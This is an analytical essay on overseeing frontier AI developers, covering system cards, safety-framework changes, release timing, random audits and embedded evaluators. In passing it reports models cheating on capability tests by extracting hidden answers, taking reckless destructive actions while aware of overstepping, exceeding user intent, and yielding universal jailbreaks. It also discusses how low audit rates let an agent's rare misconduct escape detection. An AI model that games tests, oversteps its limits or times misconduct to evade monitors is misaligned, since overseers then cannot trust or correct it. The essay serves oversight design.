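Testers can show quickly that a safeguard fails, but they need much longer to gain confidence that it holds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK institute found *universal jailbreaks* for cyberattacks in every round of tests on the model, often within hours. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer many different forbidden requests. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further tests to turn up similar ones.

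METR (2026) had trouble measuring the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that family, because the model cheated, and more days would not have solved this problem. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it threw out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these numbers reliable.

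METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI detected and shared the model's bad behavior. But it warned that future models might only be getting better at evading the developer's monitoring. It said testers cannot rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems, which embedded assessors are more likely to have. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

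### Cards of 6 to 317 pages

According to figures that circulated in July 2026, the system card for Claude Fable 5 is 319 pages long, compared with 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. These figures are close to the actual lengths.

| Model | Model released | Document published | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | After 9 April 2025 | 6 pages |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | November 2025 | 25 pages and a cover |
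| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 317 pages |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 (limited), 9 July 2026 (general) | 26 June 2026 (preview), 9 July 2026 (final) | 80 pages (final) |

The 317-page count is for the 25 June revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, so the original may have been slightly longer. The 77-page count must refer to OpenAI's preview card, because the final one came out later. The count for Gemini 3 Pro is correct but covers only one report. As Samadi points out in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Google spreads its safety claims over that report, a model card and a methods supplement, so readers have to assemble the argument themselves.

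Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) dates from May, so another claim from July, that Google had published no card for Gemini 3.5, was wrong. Google had not yet released the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the model had been out since late March without a safety report, although Google had promised such reports to the US government and at an international summit. When the six-page card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "meager". A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had not gone back on its commitments and would publish a fuller report when the final version was available to everyone. Google planned to publish one such report per model family, which could leave specialized versions without results of their own.

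The length of the cards is another problem. At three minutes a page, the Fable 5 card takes about 16 hours to read. Anthropic's next *System Card* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is dated 24 July. Anthropic then published its 186-page risk report in August and a *System Card* (2026) of more than 200 pages for Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The two Fable cards and the risk report alone come to over 700 pages from one developer in twelve weeks, or 35 hours of reading.

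Mowshowitz is one of the most thorough readers of system cards, but the cards now come out so often that his *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* mainly covers what had changed. A complete list of changes in every card would let other readers focus on the changes too. Anthropic already writes short sections on how a new model affects the analysis in its latest risk report.

Shortening the cards could make oversight worse. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* describes OpenAI's card as a light read that lacks a lot of what Anthropic includes. Splitting up the material would be a better way to save readers time. The Fable 5 card has 119 pages on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, and 56 pages of capability results, such as scores on coding and mathematics tests. Anthropic could move most of the capability results to a separate document without losing much that a safety reviewer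 needs.

Anthropic's two-page summary of its long card for Fable 5 includes several unwelcome findings. A developer that wanted to bury them would have left them out of the summary, which is all that most people read. The model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and tests of its internal workings indicate that it is aware that it is overstepping. Its responses to some conversations about suicide and self-harm had become worse. Anthropic also judged that the model stayed below the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

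OpenAI opens its GPT-5.6 card with the six most important things to know. In one, OpenAI admits that the model goes beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. None mentions the UK institute's jailbreaks, which are on page 77 of 80. The point about safeguards emphasizes that OpenAI tested them more intensively than for any earlier release. The page number has an innocent explanation, since the card covers safeguards last. But because the summary omits the jailbreaks, someone who reads only the first two pages will think the safeguards are stronger than the institute found.

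Developers also revise cards after many people have read them. For 16 days, the summary of the Fable 5 card gave the alignment risk as "low" while the detailed section gave it as "very low". The summary made the model look more dangerous than Anthropic believed it was, so the discrepancy was presumably an honest mistake.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Six days later, it expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that finding no failures in those tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Both companies list such changes at the top of the card, but a reviewer who finished with the launch version has to reopen the card to see them.

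### Safety policies revised near a launch

A developer can also make a release easier by changing the policy that governs it. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling potentially catastrophic risks. It released GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini the same week.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, describe several changes that loosened the framework. OpenAI would no longer test models before release for their ability to manipulate people on a large scale, relying instead on its terms of service and monitoring. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high"-risk model if it had taken suitable precautions, and even a "critical"-risk one if a rival had already released something similar.

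Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", mainly because it had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models. He was still glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, and other experts praised its clearer risk categories. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the framework's new treatment of manipulation, arguing that this risk is hard to measure before release.

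OpenAI published the new framework openly, so it is a poor example of a news dump. Its timing, close to that week's launches, may also be misleading, because the new risk limits probably mattered more for later models. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, according to The Next Web (2026), and OpenAI released it with restrictions. Overseers judging a policy change therefore have to ask which releases it allows that the old policy would have blocked, and those releases may come a year or more later.

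Google's policy change before Gemini 3 Pro had a more direct effect on how the company assessed the model. Google published version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* gives the model's release date as 18 November, eight weeks later. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached Google's early-warning threshold for helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach that threshold under the new framework, although it outscored Deep Think on one biology test and did about as well on another. The different result seems to come at least partly from the new assessment method.

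Google says the method is better because it estimates the real-world harm a model would do instead of focusing mainly on capability. The company also kept its safeguards, and Gemini 3 Pro still reached the warning threshold for cyberattacks. If Google had rewritten the framework to clear the model for release, it would have had reason to remove that warning too.

Google published its next revision on Friday, 17 April 2026, and frontierrisk notes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that it was the only version without a press release. These details make the release look more suspicious, but frontierrisk also judged that the update improved the framework overall, though it found the new section on governance thin. Google DeepMind's list of versions shows that the first framework, which the company announced to the press, also came out on a Friday.

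### Who decides when a model comes out

The US government began to influence release dates in the summer of 2026. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order instructs national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. They must also design a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model is covered. Developers can then give the government access up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October analysis. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points to a clause stating that nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing.

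OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company limited the first release to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to government pressure and reports OpenAI's view that such a process should not become the long-term default.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether officials get the full 30 days, or what happens if they don't finish in time. As with drugs and share offerings, what happens after a missed deadline determines who benefits when reviewers are overloaded.

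OpenAI published its preview card for GPT-5.6 while only a few partners had the model, which gave outside readers 13 days to study the card before the general release. A rule requiring such a gap would give overseers time to read without forcing developers to publish less. Developers would object to waiting, but they could use the time to finish their own tests and fix problems that readers found.

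The EU's AI Office has had its enforcement powers since August, but it has only a few dozen safety staff to use them. Its main advantage may be the 20-day standard in the code of practice, which lets it challenge a testing period as too short without reading all the results.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, addresses late disclosure by requiring developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day they deploy it. Large developers must also publish any material change to their safety framework, with their reasons, within 30 days. These requirements should prevent a repeat of Google's missing model card, as long as a company can't avoid them by calling a public release experimental. But a developer can still comply by publishing 300 pages on the morning of the launch, which leaves little time for anyone to read them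 before the release.

Developers still mostly set their own release schedules, and they sometimes slow down. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November 2026. Anthropic thought that without better safeguards the model was more likely to help criminals or take unauthorized actions such as hacking. It also limited its own employees' use of the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. OpenAI had slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra earlier in the year because of the model's cyber capability.

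These costly delays show that developers do not always put speed first. Still, Anthropic itself decides when its safeguards are good enough, and Amodei suggested that it would not stand by while competitors overtook it. Six weeks is longer than any testing period in the first table, but outside testers benefit only if they have access to the model during that time.

### Are developers choosing quiet dates?

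Anthropic's model card for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, and OpenAI's for Astra is dated 3 September. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists an update to the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. Companies tend to release worse earnings news on busy days, when fewer people look at it, so a cluster of three dates in three days is worth examining.

Competition is a more likely explanation for crowded release weeks than concealment. Developers want as much publicity as possible for a new model, and a crowded week draws attention away from the product as well as from its safety problems. Technical difficulties also affect release dates. Google missed its June deadline for Gemini 3.5 Pro, reportedly because the model was weak at coding (eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It's Still Not Here* (2026)). Competition probably also explains short testing periods, since every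 extra week of testing gives a rival another week to launch first. Outside testers then get less time, whether or not the developer intends to limit what they find.

The weekdays of the launches don't suggest concealment either. Eleven launches from August 2025 to September 2026 have exact dates above, counting both stages of GPT-5.6. Two fell on a Friday, which is about what chance would produce. One was the limited release of GPT-5.6, on terms the government had influenced. The other was Claude Opus 5, for which Anthropic reported no new concerning alignment properties.

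Launches are a poor place to look for news dumps, because so many people are watching. A developer has more freedom to time documents that come out without a product, such as incident reports, corrections and policy changes. A systematic study would list all the safety disclosures that the main developers published over several years. Raters who could not see the dates would then judge whether each disclosure was good or bad news for the company. Several pieces of bad news in one document would count as a single disclosure, because they share one date.

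Suppose the list contained 60 unwelcome disclosures, all published on weekdays. If the day were random, about 12 would fall on Fridays. The chance of 19 or more is

P(19 or more) = Σ C(60, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(60 − k), for k from 19 to 60,

where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 60 disclosures fall on Fridays. This comes to about 2 percent, so 19 Fridays would be unusual. The test could easily miss a moderate effect, though. If developers released 30 percent of their bad news on Fridays instead of 20 percent, a study of this size would find 19 or more less than half the time.

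Even if 19 of 60 unwelcome disclosures came out on Fridays, that would not establish a motive unless welcome disclosures came out on Fridays less often. If 12 of 60 welcome ones did, the difference could still easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 200 disclosures of each kind, so researchers would probably have to combine data from many companies and years.

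People seem to pay as much attention on Fridays as on other days, so a better test of deliberate timing would look at rivals' launches. Researchers could compare launches announced in advance with surprise ones, much as the studies of political timing compared foreseeable news with unforeseeable news. Deliberate timing would be the best explanation if unwelcome disclosures clustered around only the announced launches and welcome disclosures clustered around neither kind.

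The same raters could check whether developers bury bad results inside their cards. They would rank a card's findings by importance without knowing where each one appeared. Researchers would then compare welcome and unwelcome findings of equal importance, recording whether each was in the summary and how many pages came before it. The UK institute's jailbreaks, which were absent from OpenAI's summary, would be one entry. Comparing many cards from several developers would show whether that omission was typical.

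## Random audits in Indonesia and Brazil

An overseer with a few dozen staff can't examine every AI release thoroughly, but it may not need to. If it picks releases at random and penalizes misconduct heavily enough, the developers it doesn't check also have a reason to behave. The best evidence on how well this works comes from audits of local government spending. An economist ran a large experiment on village roads in Indonesia, and for more than a decade Brazil used a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit.

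### Village roads in Java

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages in East and Central Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national program funded by a World Bank loan. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by billing for more rock than it used, or for work villagers had done unpaid.

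The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of these projects. Olken arranged to raise that rate to 100 percent in 283 randomly chosen villages, which were told before construction began that auditors would come. The other 325 stayed at the usual rate. The auditors would examine the accounts, inspect the road and read out their findings at a public meeting. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so they mainly risked public shame, having to return the money and losing the next election.

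The accounts alone could not reveal theft, because every village had to report spending exactly what it had received. Once the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes in each one to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about their pay. Some material always gets lost in construction, so the team measured this loss by building four short test roads from known quantities. The missing money was the difference between what a village reported spending and what its road should have cost.

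In villages with the usual audit rate, 27.7 percent of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2 percent where an audit was certain. Olken puts the reduction at about 8 percentage points, or 30 percent of the original level. One calculation for the roads alone gave only 4.8 points, but the estimate stayed close to 9 points in every version that included culverts and other small works. Auditors had not yet visited most of the villages when the engineers came. The effect in those villages did not differ significantly from the effect in villages auditors had already visited, so the officials were evidently responding to the threat of an audit.

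Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the spending themselves. In some villages, schoolchildren or neighborhood heads delivered hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for their spending, and attendance rose by about 40 percent. Other villages received both invitations and anonymous comment forms. Missing money fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

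The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up most of the spending. Workers who are cheated have a strong reason to speak up, but a thinner road harms each villager only slightly. The comment forms helped when schools distributed them but not when neighborhood heads did, probably because the heads gave them to supporters of the project. Published system cards also depend on volunteer readers, few of whom have a personal stake in any one finding.

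Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors found something wrong in 90 percent of villages, but mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, that could not prove theft. Where the village head faced an election within two years, and so had more to lose, the estimated share of missing money dropped to about 6 percent. Some officials may also have profited by getting work for relatives, as the auditors did not check who had been hired. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road.

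Even so, the audits were worth the money, since each cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. They worked even though the villages knew they were coming, whereas the EPA's published monitoring schedule let polluters adjust. An auditor can dig up a road months after it is built, but an inspector can't go back to measure the air on an earlier day. Overseers can therefore announce an audit of lasting records more safely than an inspection of conduct on a particular day.

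### Brazil's audit lotteries

Auditing every project takes a large budget, but Brazil's program shows what auditors can do with a smaller one. In 2003 the federal comptroller's office (CGU) began choosing municipalities to audit with the machinery used for the national lottery. A typical draw selected 60 of roughly 5,500 municipalities. Ten to 15 auditors then spent up to two weeks in each one, examining a random selection of federally funded projects from the previous few years.

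*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) puts the average chance of selection at 1.3 percent per draw. Over a mayor's four-year term, the chance ranged from 8.6 to 26.4 percent, depending on the state. Mayors could not calculate the chance for their term in advance because the number of draws varied with the federal budget, from one to seven a year.

Avis and colleagues compared municipalities facing their first audit with others in the same draw that had been audited before. The earlier audits were also assigned at random, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. Auditors found about 8 percent fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited municipalities, but no clear difference in mismanagement.

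The 8 percent is the effect of one past audit, not of the whole program, since both groups faced the same chance of selection. It is probably too low, because mayors also learned from audits elsewhere. In municipalities with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbor reduced corruption by 7.5 percent, but there was no such effect in places without local media.

Avis and colleagues could not rule out that audited mayors had simply become better at hiding corruption, but they found little sign of it. The methods of corruption did not change, and auditors did not find less corruption when they returned to the same areas of spending.

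An audit could reduce corruption by helping voters remove dishonest mayors, or by making mayors afraid of losing votes or of legal punishment. The evidence suggests that fear of legal punishment mattered most. After an audit, a municipality was about 20 percent more likely to have a police crackdown on corruption or see its mayor convicted. Mayors who could not run again responded about as much as those who could, although these comparisons were imprecise. Using a mathematical model of mayors and voters, Avis and colleagues estimated that 72 percent of the reduction came from fear of legal punishment, 28 percent from fear of losing votes, and less than 1 percent from the removal of corrupt mayors. The exact shares depend on the model's assumptions, but audits would probably reduce corruption much less without prosecutors to act on them.

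An experiment within the Brazilian program tested the effect of a higher audit risk. In May 2009, CGU told 120 randomly chosen municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their annual risk of an audit to 25 percent, compared with about 5 percent elsewhere. Zamboni and Litschig (2018) found in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* that the share of public purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points. They could not tell whether some officials had moved the corruption to funds that CGU did not audit, or postponed it until the year was over.

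The same threat did not improve health care, where patients went on reporting absent doctors and clinics closed during opening hours. An official who rigs a purchase leaves documents behind and risks prison, while a doctor who skips work can dispute the patients' account and at worst loses the job. Higher audit risk also made no difference to a cash benefit for poor families, whose rules were already being followed.

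### When misconduct stops paying

Zamboni and Litschig explain these differences with a theory in the spirit of the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that people weigh the gain from a crime against the expected punishment. In its simplest form, misconduct worth g to the offender does not pay if

p × d × L > g,

where p is the audit rate, d is the chance that an audit finds the misconduct, and L is the penalty. L covers everything the offender loses when caught, including the gain itself if it has to be returned. For a penalty to follow, the audit must also produce proof, which is where the Indonesian audits often fell short.

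Suppose that the gain g is 1, the detection probability d is 0.5 and the penalty L is 20. For the expected penalty to exceed the gain, the audit rate must exceed 1 ÷ (0.5 × 20), or 10 percent. An overseer who can audit 200 of 1,000 submissions a month has a rate of 20 percent, so the expected penalty is 2, twice the gain. If the volume rises tenfold while the staff stays the same, the rate falls to 2 percent and the expected penalty to 0.2, a fifth of the gain. Breaking even again would take five times as many audits or five times the penalty. More thorough audits would not be enough on their own, because raising d from 0.5 to 1 only doubles the expected penalty.

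Raising the penalty costs less than hiring auditors, but the law usually caps it. If p is 10 percent and d is 0.5, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of a developer's global turnover gives an expected fine of at most 0.15 percent of turnover. A company that would earn more than that from a violation still has a financial reason to commit it, unless it also fears for its reputation or its access to the market. Very heavy penalties would also be unjust to a company that made an honest mistake, and a court might refuse to impose them.

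Real offenders differ in what they stand to gain, so deterrence rises gradually with the audit rate. In Indonesia, a 25-fold increase in the audit rate reduced missing money by less than a third. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might have achieved most of the benefit, with costs falling in proportion to the number of audits. In the Brazilian model, raising the chance of an audit by 10 percentage points, roughly doubling it, cut corruption by 14.6 percent among first-term mayors and 9.3 percent among second-term ones. These estimates are sensitive to the model's assumptions about how mayors form expectations.

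Publicity appears to be a weak substitute for audits. Offenders respond to the audit rate they believe in, but when Avis and colleagues simulated giving every municipality news of its neighbors' audits, corruption fell by only 1 to 2 percent. Some mayors would learn that audits were more common than they had thought, while others would learn that they were rarer.

Auditors can find more corruption with a fixed number of audits if they choose cases by risk. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, trained a program to predict corruption from municipal budgets. In their simulations, it found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as random selection did with the same number of audits. That would have been useful in Brazil, where, they report, annual audits fell from 340 in 2004 to 120 in 2012. The fieldwork for 120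 audits would occupy at most about 75 full-time staff, with up to 15 auditors spending two weeks on each audit. CGU still audits only a small share of municipalities. It audited 374 in 2025, according to its *Relatório de Gestão 2025*.

The simulations used budgets from mayors who had no reason to deceive the program. If mayors knew that the program decided where auditors went, some would rearrange their accounts to look safe. A municipality that the program always ranked as safe would face an audit rate close to zero, so the deterrence condition would fail there however heavy the penalty. The random sample that guards against a program's blind spots therefore has to be large enough to keep the threat of an audit credible.

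### One act or a hundred

Sampling is much better at finding habits than single acts. If someone repeats an act n times and the overseer samples each act independently at rate p, the chance of sampling at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table uses an audit rate of 2 percent. Its last column assumes that an audit recognizes the misconduct half the time.

| Number of acts | Chance that at least one is sampled | Chance that at least one is found |
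|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% |

An overseer with a small budget can therefore expect to discover that a coding agent regularly skips its tests, but will almost certainly miss a single occasion when it copies a customer database to an outside server. Even a habit takes time to discover, which may be acceptable if the agent is writing untidy code but not if it is stealing passwords. On average, the overseer samples the first case only after about 50 acts, and recognizes one only after about 100.

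The calculation also assumes that the overseer samples acts separately. If the overseer samples whole sessions and all 100 acts occur in one of them, the chance of seeing any is still 2 percent. Sampling a few actions from many sessions is more likely to reveal a concentrated problem, but the reviewer may see too little of each session to understand what the agent was doing. A reasonable compromise is to sample actions widely and open the full record of any session that looks suspicious.

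Once a sample reveals a fault, the overseer should search for more. This works better for AI than for villages. Catching an official in one village affects other villages only by deterring their officials. But many copies of an AI agent run on the same model, so a fault in one session probably occurs in others, and the developer can correct all the copies together.

### What an AI agent could lose

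The deterrence condition assumes an offender who has something to lose and takes the risk into account. Companies broadly fit this description, but an AI agent has no savings, career or freedom for a court to take away. A developer can shut the agent down or retrain it, but this deters the agent only if it wants to avoid that. Developers would be unwise to encourage that wish, because an agent that wants to avoid retraining also has a reason to hide its mistakes.

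Penalties can still shape an agent during training, even if the agent fears nothing. Suppose misconduct earns a reward of 1, and the developer deducts 20 when a check finds it. If each check has a 50 percent chance of finding misconduct, as before, and the developer checks a fifth of the runs, misconduct earns an average of 1 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 20), or −1, so training should make it less common. If the developer checks only 2 percent of runs, misconduct earns an average of 0.8, and training would reinforce it. An agent may also learn to misbehave only in ways that the checks don't recognize. After training ends, a penalty has no effect on the model until the developer updates it again.

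A regulator can instead fine the developer for what its agents do. The developer has money to lose and can add safeguards, so the condition applies to it as usual. But a fine can't make a developer prevent a fault it doesn't know about or doesn't know how to fix. Research on AI control, the study of how to limit harm from AI systems that may work against their overseers, gives another reason for caution, because a small audit budget protects less against an agent that chooses when to misbehave.

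### Checks before an action

Audits after the fact suit roads and public purchases because officials can return stolen money and builders can repair a thin road. When a single act can do serious, irreversible harm, the check has to come before it, which is why the FDA examines a drug before patients take it. For AI agents, such acts include deleting the only copy of a database, publishing a secret key and sending private records outside the company.

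Checking everything first would exhaust the attention budget, and people who approve a long series of prompts miss most of the dangerous ones. A rough calculation can show where an advance check is worth its cost. Let h be the share of actions that are harmful, d the chance that the check catches one, H the cost of the harm and c the cost of the check. The check is worthwhile if

h × d × H > c.

If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a check catches half of the harmful actions, and each check costs $5 of a reviewer's time, then checking is worthwhile only when the harm would exceed $100,000. By that standard, a person should approve changes to a large company's live customer database, but not every edit to a draft. An automated reviewer that caught the same share at a cent per check would be worthwhile for harms above $200. It can therefore check far more actions in advance, leaving the most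 serious ones to people.

Making an action reversible can remove the need for an advance check. If deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days, an overseer has 30 days to find a mistaken deletion. Delaying an agent's emails before they leave the company gives the overseer time to stop a harmful one. But the delay has to be longer than the overseer takes to work through the backlog, or the harmful email will go out before anyone reviews it.

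## Examiners who work inside the company

An overseer who reviews a sample of finished work may not see it until weeks after the harm, and checking every action in advance is impractical. Banking regulators use a third arrangement. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examine the largest banks all year, and many of their examiners have long had desks inside the banks. They read internal risk reports, sit in on meetings and question the people who make the decisions. The law entitles them to see the bank's records.

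A company has a harder time exploiting an examiner's limited attention when the examiner is always there. A bank can tidy its books for a two-week inspection in March, but examiners who are also present in February and April will notice the difference. Publishing a loss on a busy day doesn't hide it from examiners who watched it grow. Handing over 10,000 pages hides little if the examiner can ask the author which ten matter. A resident examiner largely chooses what to read instead of depending on what the company sends, as outside readers do.

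In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage to attack it. Embedded assessors have worked in AI companies for only a few months, so banking offers better evidence of what they might achieve.

### Supervisors' hours and bank risk

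Supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them, so simply comparing banks that get more supervision with banks that get less would make supervision look harmful. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser avoided this problem by using a bank's size rank within its Federal Reserve district. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, each with its own supervisors. The supervisors' time records showed that the largest banks in a district got more attention than their size, complexity and risk could explain. A bank that ranks third in a district of small banks may therefore get more attention than a near-identical bank that ranks twentieth in a district with many larger ones.

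The three economists matched similar banks of these two kinds. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and industry downturns hurt them less. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. Matching can't fully rule out that being prominent in a district might bring other pressures to behave cautiously. The study also measured the effect of attention in general, rather than the effect of having examiners work inside the bank.

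Extra attention for one bank usually means less for another. Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend studied this trade-off in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (2022) by fitting a mathematical model of supervisors' choices to records of the hours that Federal Reserve staff worked. They found that supervision reduced risk and that larger banks needed fewer hours of supervision per dollar of assets.

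After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve shifted supervision hours toward the largest banks. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that this increased the average risk across all banks, because the others got less supervision. The shift may still have been sensible, since a giant bank's failure does far more damage than a small one's. AI evaluators face a similar choice, because they can't spend the same hours at two developers.

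### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, which found that its examiners had seen many of the problems. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings (formal demands to fix something), about three times as many as similar banks.

The bank had also outgrown the way the Federal Reserve supervised it. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, from $71 billion to $211 billion. In 2021 the Federal Reserve moved the bank from a team for regional banks to one for larger banks, and the second team did not complete its first full rating until August 2022. That team then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action over the bank's management and had not delivered it when the bank failed.

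Rising interest rates had reduced the value of the bank's bonds, and this was central to its collapse. Examiners noted weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. According to the review, staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff was also stretched, shrinking by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent.

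In Karl Deutsch's terms, the examiners noticed the target but were too slow to choose and carry out a response. More time inside the bank might only have produced a 32nd finding. Automatic consequences can help with this kind of failure. Since 1991, US law has required regulators to restrict a bank whose capital falls below set levels. But Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital stayed above those levels, partly because the rules let it exclude losses on its bonds. An AI regulator could instead tie the consequence to the findings, for example by barring new releases while a serious finding is more than 60 days overdue.

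### Examiners who grow too close

An examiner who works beside a bank's staff for years relies on them for information and may come to see things their way, or hope for a job at the bank. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. Beim found examiners too deferential to the banks. One employee reported seeing this deference take hold within three weeks of starting the job.

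Regulators usually respond with *rotation*, moving examiners to another bank after a few years. US law also stops senior examiners from taking a job at a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the regulator. Rotation can slow supervision because new examiners have to learn the bank, and the change of teams at Silicon Valley Bank contributed to the delay. If deference can begin within weeks, moving examiners every five years will come too late to prevent much of it.

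Rotating whole agencies may reveal more. Federal and state examiners take turns at many US banks on a timetable set by law. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 paper by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compared their ratings of the same banks and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. This difference would have been hard to detect if the agencies had not alternated. The paper found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks. The states gave more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources.

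### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies used to bring in most outside evaluators only for the short testing period before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

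On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would get employee-like access. The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto publication, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasizes. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

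In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. The four agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, are narrower.

| Assessor | People and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks from the company's models and how it manages them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether it would notice |
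| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), then its monitoring |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Length not given | The internal workings of models during training |

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this work to contract work. The other three are closer to examiners, but OpenAI limits what they can examine. METR, for example, can set its own priorities, but only within the training run that OpenAI has agreed to open.

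Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the nonprofit's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will see a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of transcripts from earlier runs. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

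OpenAI knows which six weeks Transluce will be there, just as a factory owner once knew which days the EPA would take samples. The old transcripts make this less of a problem, because the company can't change how its models behaved in runs that have already finished. Engineers could likewise dig up the roads in Java months later. But OpenAI still chooses which tests to show, which is a weakness. A random sample from a complete list of tests would be harder for the company to arrange in its favor.

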